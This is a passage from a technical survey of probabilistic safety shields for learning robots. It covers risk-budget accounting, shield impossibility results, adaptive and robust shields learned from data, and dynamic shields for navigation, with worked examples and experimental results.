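In Axelrod and colleagues' first example, a robot tosses a fair coin. On heads it takes a path whose risk is 1.5 times the limit, and on tails a path whose risk is half the limit. If the limit is 0.02, the paths have risks of 0.03 and 0.01, and the policy as a whole meets the limit with a risk of 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02. But after heads, the robot takes a path that exceeds the limit on its own, as did the parcel robot that chose its route at random. Axelrod and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for every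 sequence of observations, not just on average.

The other example involves no coin. A robot has a limit of 0.3 and follows a plan with exactly that risk, almost all of it at the first obstacle. Once it has passed this obstacle, the rest of the plan is nearly free of risk. The robot then switches to a shorter path, which also has a risk of 0.3. At every moment it has a plan within the limit, but the probability of a collision over the whole trip is

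$$0.3+0.7\times0.3=0.51.$$

A third such plan would raise it to about 0.66. The chain-cleaning vehicle, which reset its risk limit before each check, had the same flaw.

As a remedy, Axelrod and colleagues add the risk already taken to the risk still ahead. If $p_u$ is the risk of a collision at time $u$, given what the robot knows at that time, then at every time $t$ the robot must satisfy

$$\int_0^t p_u\,du+\int_t^\infty E[p_u]\,du\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

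After taking a risk of 0.1 under a limit of 0.3, the robot may only follow plans whose remaining risk is at most 0.2. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the robot reaches the rest of the mission with probability 0.9. A remaining risk of 0.22 would still keep the total within 0.3.

The robot must also have a complete plan at all times, based on what it already knows. It may not set off hoping that a later camera image will reveal a safe way through. Axelrod and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to guarding against an adversary who can cut off the robot's observations at any moment. New information can still help. In a small simulation, the robot got a better estimate of one obstacle when it was halfway along its path and switched to a shorter route without exceeding its limit.

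Such accounting can prevent a robot from completing its mission. A robot that uses up its risk allowance early has to find a path with no further risk, and there may not be one.

### Why a shield cannot have it both ways

Adding up past and future risk requires the robot's plan, which the shield of a learning robot does not have. The impossibility result by Heck and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, follows from this.

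Suppose chance determines whether a robot enters the left or the right corridor, each with probability 0.5. Each corridor has a shortcut that is certain to destroy the robot and a detour that carries no risk. The owner accepts a total risk of 0.5.

| Policy | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Detour in both corridors | 0 | yes |
| Shortcut only in the left corridor | 0.5 | yes |
| Shortcut only in the right corridor | 0.5 | yes |
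| Shortcut in both corridors | 1 | no |

When the robot proposes the shortcut in the left corridor, the shield can either block or allow it. Blocking it interferes with an acceptable policy, the one that takes the shortcut only on the left. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the shortcut on the right, because otherwise the robot could take both. This interferes with the policy that takes the shortcut only on the right, which is also acceptable. No shield can therefore guarantee the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy.

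The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the limit is 0.05, and the robot reaches the fork with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes safely. The total risk is then at most 0.05 exactly when the risk at the fork is at most 0.5.

This problem does not arise if the shield has access to the whole policy, because it can then check what the robot would do in the other corridor. Narasimhan and colleagues can therefore leave a known controller unchanged when it already meets the requirement. A robot that is still learning, however, has no fixed policy to check.

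### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that track the robot's choices and differ in their assumptions about the paths it did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable risk in state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the lowest achievable risk after the robot makes the choice $d$ there. The difference is the extra risk of that choice. The shield weights it by the probability of reaching that point and adds up the results:

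$$\text{risk incurred}=\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the robot's path up to step $k$. The robot may choose freely as long as this sum does not exceed the limit minus the lowest risk achievable at the start. After that, the shield allows only the safest actions.

This solves the problem in the four-step robot example. The first risky action adds 0.1 to the sum, which uses up the limit. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. The robot can take the risk once, at any of the four steps.

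At the fork, however, the optimistic shield fails. The shortcut on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the risk, which is just acceptable. The same calculation allows the shortcut on the right if chance sends the robot there, so a robot that always takes the shortcut is certain to be destroyed. The optimistic shield therefore does not guarantee the limit, although it never interferes with a policy that stays within it.

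The pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much each choice has lowered the highest possible risk, and permits risky actions only when these reductions bring the total risk within the limit. It blocks both shortcuts at the fork.

With four steps, the highest possible risk is about 0.344, so the robot has to lower it by 0.244 before it may take any risk. Choosing the safe action three times lowers it by 0.073, 0.081 and 0.090, which is exactly enough. The robot may therefore take the risky action only at the last step. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit, but it can delay permission to take risks for so long that the robot may never get to use it.

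A saturated shield lies between the two. It guarantees the limit, and allowing any other policy as well would break that guarantee. At the fork, one saturated shield allows only the left shortcut and another allows only the right one. If the robot chooses at random, the shield can also divide the risk, for example by allowing the left shortcut with probability up to 0.3 and the right one with probability up to 0.7. The total risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

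Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. There are usually many, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing among them. If the two corridors lead to different customers, choosing a shield means deciding which customer's delivery is worth a risk.

### Building a shield from the robot's own choices

There is no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, but Heck and colleagues show how to approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the robot's choices, each recorded with the history that preceded it. For each choice, they compute the highest risk of any policy that the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice. They add the choice to the shield only if this risk is within the limit.

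The order of the log affects which risks the shield allows. If the log starts with the shortcut on the left, the shield adds it and will never allow the one on the right. A useless risk early in the log can therefore use up the allowance that a useful one needs later.

The robot can also build its shield over successive missions. The shield blocks any new risky choice the robot proposes. After the mission, the algorithm checks whether it can add that choice to the ones the shield allows, and if so, the robot may make it from the next mission on. The limit holds for every mission because the shield doesn't change during a mission.

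Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield immediately, which would spare the robot the wait, is unsafe. The fork shows why. A robot in the left corridor proposes the left shortcut, and since the shield has not yet allowed any other risk, it adds the shortcut. If chance had sent the robot right, the shield would have added the right shortcut instead. Each resulting shield is safe on its own, but the robot takes the shortcut wherever it ends up, so the total risk is 1. Because the updates depend on which branch the mission has taken, they can use the same risk allowance once in every branch.

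If a robot that adapts online switches between shields in the middle of a mission, the shields together may fail to guarantee the limit, even if each one guarantees it on its own.

### Drones that deliver in simulation

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four small simulated tasks, two of which involve a delivery drone that avoids obstacles and other drones. The table shows the results for a drone trained only for reward, with a risk limit of 0.2. The "additive" shield, a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues, allows an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk by no more than a fixed amount. "Choices allowed" is the share of the drone's proposed actions that the shield left unchanged.

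| Shield | Risk, small map | Choices allowed | Risk, large map | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Classical (no avoidable risk) | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Additive | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |
| Built while working | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |

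The shields built from the drone's own choices stayed within the risk limit while using most of it. On the large map, they left more than four times as many choices unchanged as the classical shield. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit on both maps, and the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one.

The additive shield did best on the large map, but only by luck. It exceeded the limit on the small map, and it allowed a risk of 0.101 when the drone moved at random on the large map, where the limit was 0.05. The original shield, with its relative rule, behaved exactly like the classical one in all these tests, because the drone could always avoid all risk.

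Heck and colleagues also tried a simpler shield that ignores the robot's history. With the same drone and limit, it allowed only 24% of choices on the small map and 16% on the large one. In a task about managing a device's power, it sometimes allowed more than the shields with memory, because once it allows a choice in a state, it allows that choice there from then on.

The shields need only modest computation and memory. The one built during operation answered at least 700 queries per second in these tests, and none needed more than 500 megabytes. They do need a fair amount of experience, though. Those built from a log were mostly close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps, or 800 missions of 50 steps. A delivery drone might take months to collect that much data, unless its owner can generate it in a simulator.

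All these results assume that the model is exactly right. The tests used the same model to compute the shield and to measure the risk, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well a shield works when the model is wrong. The robots in the next section have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

### Whether the robot still finishes

None of the shields by Heck and colleagues guarantees that the robot will complete its mission. The tests measure how many choices a shield leaves unblocked but not how many parcels arrive, even though a single blocked action can make a drone's delivery fail.

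The optimistic shield comes closest to preserving a policy's probability of completing the mission. It never changes a policy that is within the risk limit, so such a policy with a 0.9 probability of completing the mission keeps that probability behind the shield. The other shields preserve this probability only for the policies they allow.

When the shields by Heck and colleagues block an action, they fall back on the safest actions, which may be useless for the mission. Suppose the parcel robot has a risk limit of 0.02 and proposes the short route, which has a risk of 0.05. The shield blocks it and makes the robot stand still, because that is the only action without risk. The long route is within the limit and completes the mission with probability 0.89, but the shield does not search for it. A learning robot may discover the long route, since standing still earns no reward, but a robot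 with a fixed policy will stay at the door.

Designers can instead make the goal part of the requirement. Narasimhan and colleagues do this in a simulation where a robot has 50 steps to cross a grid without hitting a moving obstacle. Their shield is designed to maintain a required probability of reaching the goal without a collision, rather than just of avoiding one. As they raised the required probability, the robot collided less often, but it also reached the goal less often, and more runs ended in a draw, with the robot still on its way. If the requirement has no deadline, the shield needs the same careful tie-breaking as value iteration, or it may allow the robot to wait forever. Some of the shields for ground robots discussed later enforce progress directly.

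## Robots that learn their model while a shield limits their actions

The shields in the last section need a model of the dangers before the robot starts work. A robot in a new building may have a map of the corridors but not know how often its wheels slip in each one. If it measured the slips before a shield was computed, it would be unprotected while measuring. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the robot work, measure and improve its shield at the same time.

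They assume that the robot knows which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. The robot in the new building would know that it may slip at a certain corner but would have to learn how often.

### Act, count, estimate, recompute

The robot learns with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of every action in every state. At most steps, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate among those the shield allows. A program counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. After every 1,000 episodes, it converts the counts into an interval for each transition probability, and the model checker PRISM computes a new shield from the resulting interval MDP. The new shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which transitions the program counts next.

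Like TempestPy in the last section, the shield uses a fixed risk limit. It allows an action if the robot can still stay safe over the next $h$ steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. By default, $\theta$ is 0.05 and $h$ is 100. If no action qualifies, the shield allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. The shield does not account for the risk the robot has already taken, so 0.05 does not bound the risk of a whole mission.

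The fallback rule matters most at the start. Without data, every action has a bad worst case, and if all actions look almost equally bad, the shield allows nearly all of them. The robot may therefore have the least protection in its first 1,000 episodes, when it has the least experience.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the robot has taken an action $N$ times and slipped in a certain share of these attempts. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whose shield Brorholt and colleagues adapted, use Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far the true slip probability may be from this share. With probability at least $1-d$, the difference is at most

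$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2N}}.$$

For $d=0.001$, this half-width is about 0.195 after 100 visits, 0.062 after 1,000 and 0.0195 after 10,000. The robot needs a hundred times as much data to make the interval ten times narrower.

Here $d$ is the chance that a single interval misses the true value. A shield depends on many intervals, so Galesloot and colleagues divide the total allowed chance of error among them. With 100 uncertain transitions and $d=0.001$ for each, the chance that any interval is wrong is at most 0.1. A model with 10,000 uncertain transitions would need $d=0.00001$ for the same bound, which raises the half-width after 100 visits only from 0.195 to 0.247. The larger model is still much harder to learn, because the robot has to visit each of its states 100 times.

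Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary for rare events, because the width of its interval does not depend on how often the event occurred. Suppose an action has never caused an accident and the robot needs an upper bound of 0.05 on the risk of one, again with $d=0.001$. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,520 attempts, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count, requires 149.

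The default method in the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues gives much narrower intervals, but without a guarantee for any finite amount of data. It starts from a prior interval that counts as much as 5 or 10 observations, depending on whether the data agree with it. If the prior interval for a slip runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the robot slips in 20 of 100 attempts, the new bounds are

$$\frac{10\times0.1+20}{10+100}\approx0.19\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10\times0.9+20}{10+100}\approx0.26.$$

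Hoeffding's inequality would give an interval of about 0.005 to 0.395, and even an ordinary 95% confidence interval would be about 0.13 to 0.29. Like the Bayesian intervals of the chain-cleaning vehicle, the narrow interval reflects uncertainty about the prior but omits most of the chance variation in the data. Brorholt and colleagues also tested Hoeffding-type intervals and a method that uses a single estimate for each probability. All of these methods converge to the true probabilities if the robot keeps visiting every transition.

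### What to do with an uncertain action

Suppose the data show that an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows it. If more data narrow the interval to between 12% and 18%, both shields allow the action. If the interval instead narrows to between 22% and 28%, both block it.

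But a robot behind the robust shield may never collect these data, because the shield can block the action it would have to take to get them. If two actions have the same upper bound on their risk, the shield treats them alike, even if one has often gone wrong and the robot has hardly tried the other. The optimistic shield lets the robot try such actions and learn their risk, but it allows some accidents. If the limit is 5% and an action's true risk is 2%, the half-width of the confidence interval has to shrink to 0.03 before the robust shield allows the action. With Hoeffding's inequality and $d=0.001$, that takes about 4,200 visits.

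### Five simulated environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations, each with 100 repetitions, in five simulated environments. In "aircraft", a plane has to keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant has to get past a predator and may slip towards it. "Sinkholes" has several goals and holes. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in, and can leave early through an exit.

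Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes in crossroads and 99.2% in gravity, even though the learner received a penalty for each violation. With the default adaptive shield, these rates were 0% and about 4%. The rate was also below 5% in antlion and sinkholes, but it was 8.3% in aircraft. The other plane's random movements took more data to learn than fixed obstacles, so the aircraft's shield mostly used its fallback rule.

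Robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones. In the aircraft case, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, which narrowed the route's intervals. The robust shield then kept the agent on this route because alternatives that might have been safer still had wide intervals.

In gravity, a shield that used the true probabilities gave an average reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield, which did not know the probabilities, was about as safe, but its average reward was only 8.27.

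The lookahead had a large effect in two of the environments:

| Lookahead (steps) | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0% | 5.12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0% | 5.12 |

In gravity, lengthening the lookahead gradually increased safety but reduced reward. At 200 steps, few episodes were unsafe, but the agent earned very little at the checkpoints. In crossroads, lengthening the lookahead from 6 to 75 steps did not help. The agent has to choose its road at the start, and the shield blocked the dangerous road only with a lookahead of 100 steps, the full length of the road. A designer who tested only 6, 25 and 75 steps might have concluded that the lookahead did not matter.

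No single interval between updates was best either. In the gravity environment, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2% to 0%, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. In the antlion environment, the same change raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7% and lowered the reward from 6.06 to −10.74. An early shield is based on few observations, so it may confine the agent to the first poor route it finds. Each update also changes which actions are available, and in three of the environments the reward dropped temporarily while the agent adjusted.

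### Exploring outside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues let the robot bypass the robust shield so that it can still collect enough data. At each step, with probability 0.05, the robot picks an action at random from all available actions, including those the shield blocks. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agents in the antlion and gravity environments stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable path, so they missed better routes.

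This removes any guarantee during learning. In an episode of 100 steps, the probability that the robot makes at least one choice without the shield is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 0.994. Many of these choices will be harmless, but one may send the robot down the stairs even if the shield's model is perfect. The percentages above describe the policy after training. During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the shield with the true probabilities in most environments, but this is a measured result, not a bound.

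Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing the random choices towards states and actions that the robot has rarely tried. The robot would learn more from each risk, but it would still take risks the shield forbids. They also propose starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. For a physical robot, both ideas make more sense where accidents do little harm than on a real mission.

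### Exploring only where there is a way back

An older method avoids these gambles by assuming more about the world. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm for a robot that knows exactly where each move will take it but not which places are safe. The paper's example is a Mars rover that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and has no elevation map.

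SafeMDP relies on safety changing gradually from place to place. Suppose a place is safe if its safety score is at least 2, the rover's current location scores at least 3 with high confidence, and the score can change by at most 0.5 per metre. Every place within 2 metres must then be safe, even if the rover has never been there. The algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, to turn noisy measurements into confidence intervals for the scores.

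A rover can get stuck in a place that is itself safe, such as the flat floor of a crater whose walls are too steep to climb. SafeMDP therefore lets the rover enter a place only if the rover can classify it as safe, reach it from the area already considered safe, and return to that area through places also classified as safe. Among the permitted places where a good measurement could enlarge the safe area, the rover heads for the one whose score is most uncertain.

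Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the rover never visits an unsafe place and eventually explores everything it could safely reach and return from, up to a stated accuracy. This is also a kind of completion guarantee, because if the mission's goal lies in this region, the rover will find a safe route to it after a finite number of measurements. If the only route crosses ground the rover cannot certify as safe, it will never reach the goal. The rover needs a safe area to start from, and the designer has to know how quickly safety can change from place to place.

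In a simulation with real height data from Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable part of a 120 by 70 metre area and stayed out of its crater. Without the rule that it must be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. A rover that explored at random eventually attempted an unsafe move. Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than their theorem requires, aiming for safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run. The simulation therefore shows that the idea can work on realistic terrain, but does not test the guarantee.

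### A proof for uncertain probabilities

SafeMDP does not cover wheels that slip at random. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows random outcomes and proves that its shield keeps the risk over the whole mission within a set limit, as long as every interval contains the true probability. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a robot restricted by the shield can still earn almost as much reward as under any safe policy.

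This does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues that no shield can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged, because the learner here must give the shield more than its next action. The learner starts with a budget equal to the risk limit. At every step, it must also specify how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The worst-case average of these amounts must not exceed the current budget, and each amount must be at least the lowest risk that the robot can achieve from that state in the worst case.

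In the fork example from the last section, the robot is equally likely to go left or right, each corridor has a deadly shortcut, and the limit is 0.5. Before reaching the fork, the robot can assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, since the average is 0.5. It may then take the shortcut on the left but not on the right. It can also assign the budgets the other way round, so each of the acceptable policies remains possible. It cannot assign 1 to both corridors, because the average would be 1, above the limit.

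If the robot knows only that the probability of going left is between 0.4 and 0.6, the first plan is too risky, because its worst-case average is 0.6. The robot can instead assign about 0.83 to the left corridor, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. It may then take the shortcut there with probability 0.83 and must otherwise take the detour. As the interval narrows, the allowed probability of taking the shortcut rises towards 1.

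The final guarantee involves two probabilities, the confidence in the intervals and the limit on the robot's risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the overall confidence in the intervals at 95%. If the risk limit is 0.05, then with 95% confidence the robot's true risk is at most 0.05. In the remaining cases at least one interval is wrong, and the theorem does not bound the risk.

The shield was tested in two versions each of three environments: media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The robust shields stayed within the risk limit, while shields that used a single estimate for each probability often exceeded it when data were scarce. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. More data narrowed the intervals and brought the reward close to that of a shield with the true probabilities. Each result is an average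 over three training runs with 15 test episodes each, which is too few to detect small violations, so the evidence for the guarantee is mainly the proof.

These shields are safe during learning because a simulator supplied the data for them beforehand, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A robot without a simulator would have to collect such data itself. To learn how often it falls when driving beside a staircase, for example, it would have to drive there many times.

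Galesloot and colleagues instead use existing records, such as logs from robots that have already done the same job. They include the goal in the requirement, so their shield identifies actions with a high worst-case probability of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. In 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, shielded learners generally did better than unshielded ones when the logs were small. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run. But on a simulated frozen lake, small logs led to policies that avoided the holes and never reached the goal. Although the requirement included reaching the goal, there was too little data for any route to have a high enough worst-case probability of success.

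### Using the same data twice

Changing a shield repeatedly raises a statistical problem that computing it once does not. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) looks for a set of states in which a robot can remain for a given number of steps with high probability. Its basic theorem applies to a set chosen in advance, but not to one that an algorithm selects by searching the data, because that set may look safe only by chance.

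Their remedy is to use separate data for finding a set and for checking it. The learner's experience produces a candidate set, and the robot then collects fresh data in independent runs. If the candidate passes a single check on these data, the robot adopts the new shield. Otherwise it keeps the old one. Each update needs a new batch of data, and the policy that collects it must not depend on the current learner or shield. The robot therefore needs other protection during these runs, possibly the shield it started with.

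Intervals for every transition cause less trouble, because if all of them are correct, any shield computed from them is sound. But each update could introduce a wrong interval. Brorholt and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.1 for each set of Hoeffding-type intervals. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the program recomputes the shield nine times after the start, so the chance of at least one faulty set could be as high as 0.9. Dividing the allowance by nine would solve this and widen the intervals only slightly, raising the half-width after 100 visits from 0.195 to about 0.221.

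Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of attempts does not depend on their results. A robot that avoids places where it has failed, as the office robots did, breaks this assumption. A guarantee for a robot that chooses its own data should use somewhat wider intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated car that has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. With both learning methods they tried, the shield raised the number of training runs without an unsafe step from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one method but fell from 23 to 20 with the other. A cautious shield may stop the car from building up momentum. Thirty safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The experiments also used a hand-tuned width for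 the confidence bounds, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### When old observations stop being true

The guarantees from Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals hold only if each probability stays the same while the robot learns it. Brorholt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers any probabilities within its intervals, even ones that vary from step to step, but the intervals are justified only if the probabilities stayed fixed while the data were collected. SafeMDP depends even more strongly on an unchanging world. It never widens an interval, so any place it classifies as safe stays in the safe area permanently. If a rockfall later blocks the rover's way back, the algorithm cannot withdraw the classification.

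As with the underwater vehicle, a long record delays the response to a change. Suppose a robot has crossed a floor 10,000 times and slipped 2% of the time. The floor then gets wet, and the slip probability rises to 20%. After another 1,000 crossings, the robot has slipped 400 times in 11,000, or 3.6%. With $d=0.001$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from about 1.8% to 5.5%. A robust shield would use 5.5% as the worst case, although the true probability is 20%. If the robot had made only 100 crossings before the floor got wet, its average after the same 1,000 wet crossings would be about 18%, and its interval would include the true value.

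One answer is to give old observations less weight. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) did this for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, a forerunner of the present method. Before recording a new observation for a state and action, their program multiplies the old counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. In their tests, it recomputed the shield every 500 seconds. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, closing a section of highway crowded cars onto side roads whose traffic lights had a controller designed for normal traffic. Adaptive shields at six junctions cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. These shields balance queue length against a penalty for overruling the controller, and they don't bound the probability of an accident.

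Discounting would also limit how precise a safety guarantee could become. With $\lambda=0.9$, the weighted average is never more reliable than an ordinary average of 19 observations. For $d=0.001$, the half-width of a Hoeffding interval would stay at about 0.45 no matter how long the robot worked. With $\lambda=0.999$, the limits are about 2,000 observations and a half-width of 0.044, but the estimate then takes hundreds of observations to follow a change. A robot that has to certify a risk of 1% in a world that changes every few hundred observations would therefore need evidence beyond its counts, such as a sensor that detects water on the floor.

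### Limiting how far the policy may change

When a robot learns a new task, its policy may become unsafe on the old one. Neural networks are prone to this because an update that improves their behaviour in one situation can alter it in others. A shield could catch the resulting mistakes, but the policy would always depend on it. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead restricts the updates so that the policy remains safe on the old task without a shield.

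The method needs a list of the actions that may lead directly to an unsafe state, but no probabilities. It starts from a policy that is safe on the old task and calculates how far each of the network's parameters may move before the policy could choose a listed action. These limits form a box around the original parameters. After each learning step on the new task, the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

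The method checks the box by computing a lower bound on the total probability that any policy inside it gives to the safe actions. Suppose a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one. If the safe actions together have a probability above 3/4, at least one of them has more than 1/4 and the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so a robot that always takes its most probable action will take a safe one. If the bound is high enough in every state with an unsafe action, every policy in the box is safe on the old task. The proof does not cover a robot that picks actions at random according to their probabilities.

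Anisimov and colleagues trained agents to cross a small frozen lake, then moved the holes and continued training. With every method they compared, the agents always reached the goal on the new lake. When returned to the old lake, the agents avoided the holes in 1 of 10 runs after unrestricted training, in 6 of 10 after training with a penalty for changing important parameters, and in all 10 after training with SafeAdapt.

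The certificate covers the old holes but not the new ones. It would suit a robot that alternates between two buildings and must not forget the first while it learns the second. If a robot's only building has changed, the certificate guarantees safety only for the old layout. The theorem also does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that completes either task. In one of the ten runs on the frozen lake, the updated agent still avoided every old hole but no longer reached the old goal.

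## Ground robots whose shield changes as obstacles and tasks appear

The learning robots in the last section had to estimate probabilities, but they were told from the start what to avoid and where to go. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar warehouse has a model of its own motion, but it detects shelves and pallets only when they come within sensor range, and its operators may add stops along the way. A shield computed in advance does not cover these changes, and the robot keeps moving while a computer works out a new one.

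*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that is mostly computed before the robot sets out. The model uses fixed bounds on disturbances, not probabilities. The shield guards against every disturbance within those bounds, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

### One small shield for every cell

The shield covers a square grid of cells around the robot. The coarsest grid in the study has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, each of which may contain an obstacle. That allows 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) arrangements of obstacles, far too many to compute a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues instead compute 400 small shields, one for each cell that could be blocked. At run time, the program combines the small shields for the cells that are blocked.

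A small shield lists, for every position and heading, the actions after which the robot can still avoid the blocked cell forever. To combine several small shields, the program first keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This may leave dead ends. Suppose a passage ends in a fork, a pallet blocks the left branch, a shelf blocks the right one, and the robot cannot reverse. Each obstacle's shield lets the robot enter the passage because it treats the other branch as free. At the fork, the two shields have no permitted action in common. The program therefore removes the fork and works backwards from it, as the drone's synthesis algorithm did from a forbidden cell.

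This shortcut does not make the shield more restrictive. Each small shield allows every action that is safe for its own obstacle, so any controller that avoids both obstacles and never gets stuck must use only actions that both small shields allow. The combined shield is therefore the same as one computed from scratch on the same grid. A coarse grid can still make the shield block safe actions, because the program treats a cell as blocked even if an obstacle covers only a corner of it.

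### Keeping the old shield until a new one fits

The robot cannot see beyond its square, so the shield treats everything outside as blocked and must be able to keep the robot inside the square indefinitely. As the robot moves, the square moves with it, and the program computes a new shield from what the sensors now detect.

Sometimes the new shield does not cover the robot's current state. Suppose the robot cannot stop, so it needs enough room to drive in a circle. It has found one in the old square. As it moves right, a pillar comes into view on the right, and the new fence cuts off part of the old circle on the left. No complete circle fits in the new square, so the new shield permits no action.

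The old circle is still free of obstacles, however, because the robot has seen all of it, so the handover rule keeps the old shield in use until the program finds a new one that covers the robot's state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a permitted action and never hits an obstacle, however long it drives. By contrast, Könighofer and colleagues computed shields just ahead of a service robot, and these accounted for only a fixed number of future steps.

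The proof assumes that the first shield covers the robot's starting state and that all obstacles are stationary. If a forklift parked on the old circle, the old shield would become invalid just when the robot depends on it.

The tests used a simulated vehicle with a learned controller. The preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes:

| Side of a cell | Building the model | Computing the small shields |
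|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Corsi and colleagues then ran 70 random navigation tasks with each grid. Combining the small shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. Computing a shield from scratch took up to five times as long, and the difference was largest on the finest grid.

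These times are still long for a vehicle whose model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. At full speed, the vehicle drives from the centre of its square to the edge in 2.5 seconds, so an update that takes a few seconds may arrive after it has reached the edge. The old shield would keep it safe until then, but it would have to slow down or turn back.

The vehicle never hit an obstacle, as the theorem predicts, but it sometimes got stuck. When the shield rejects an action, it substitutes the permitted action numerically closest to it, which may not bring the vehicle nearer to its goal. Corsi and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

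### Actions that must keep recurring

Counting safety violations does not show whether a robot is stuck. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot arm whose shield received the coordinates of the origin at every step instead of the arm's true position. The origin lay inside a forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every action. The arm had no safety violations, but it also completed no tasks.

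Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present shields that enforce progress as well as safety. STARs stands for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". A strategy template is a set of local rules that describes infinitely many successful policies at once. Suppose a warehouse robot must never drive onto the stairs, must eventually stop using a loading bay that is due to close, and must keep returning to its charger. Its template has three parts:

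- **Unsafe actions**, which the robot may never take. Driving onto the stairs is one.
- **Co-live actions**, which the robot may take only a finite number of times. Driving to the loading bay is one.
- **Live groups**, which are sets of actions that make progress. If the robot keeps returning to places where a group's actions start, it must also keep taking at least one of them. The turns towards the charger form such a group.

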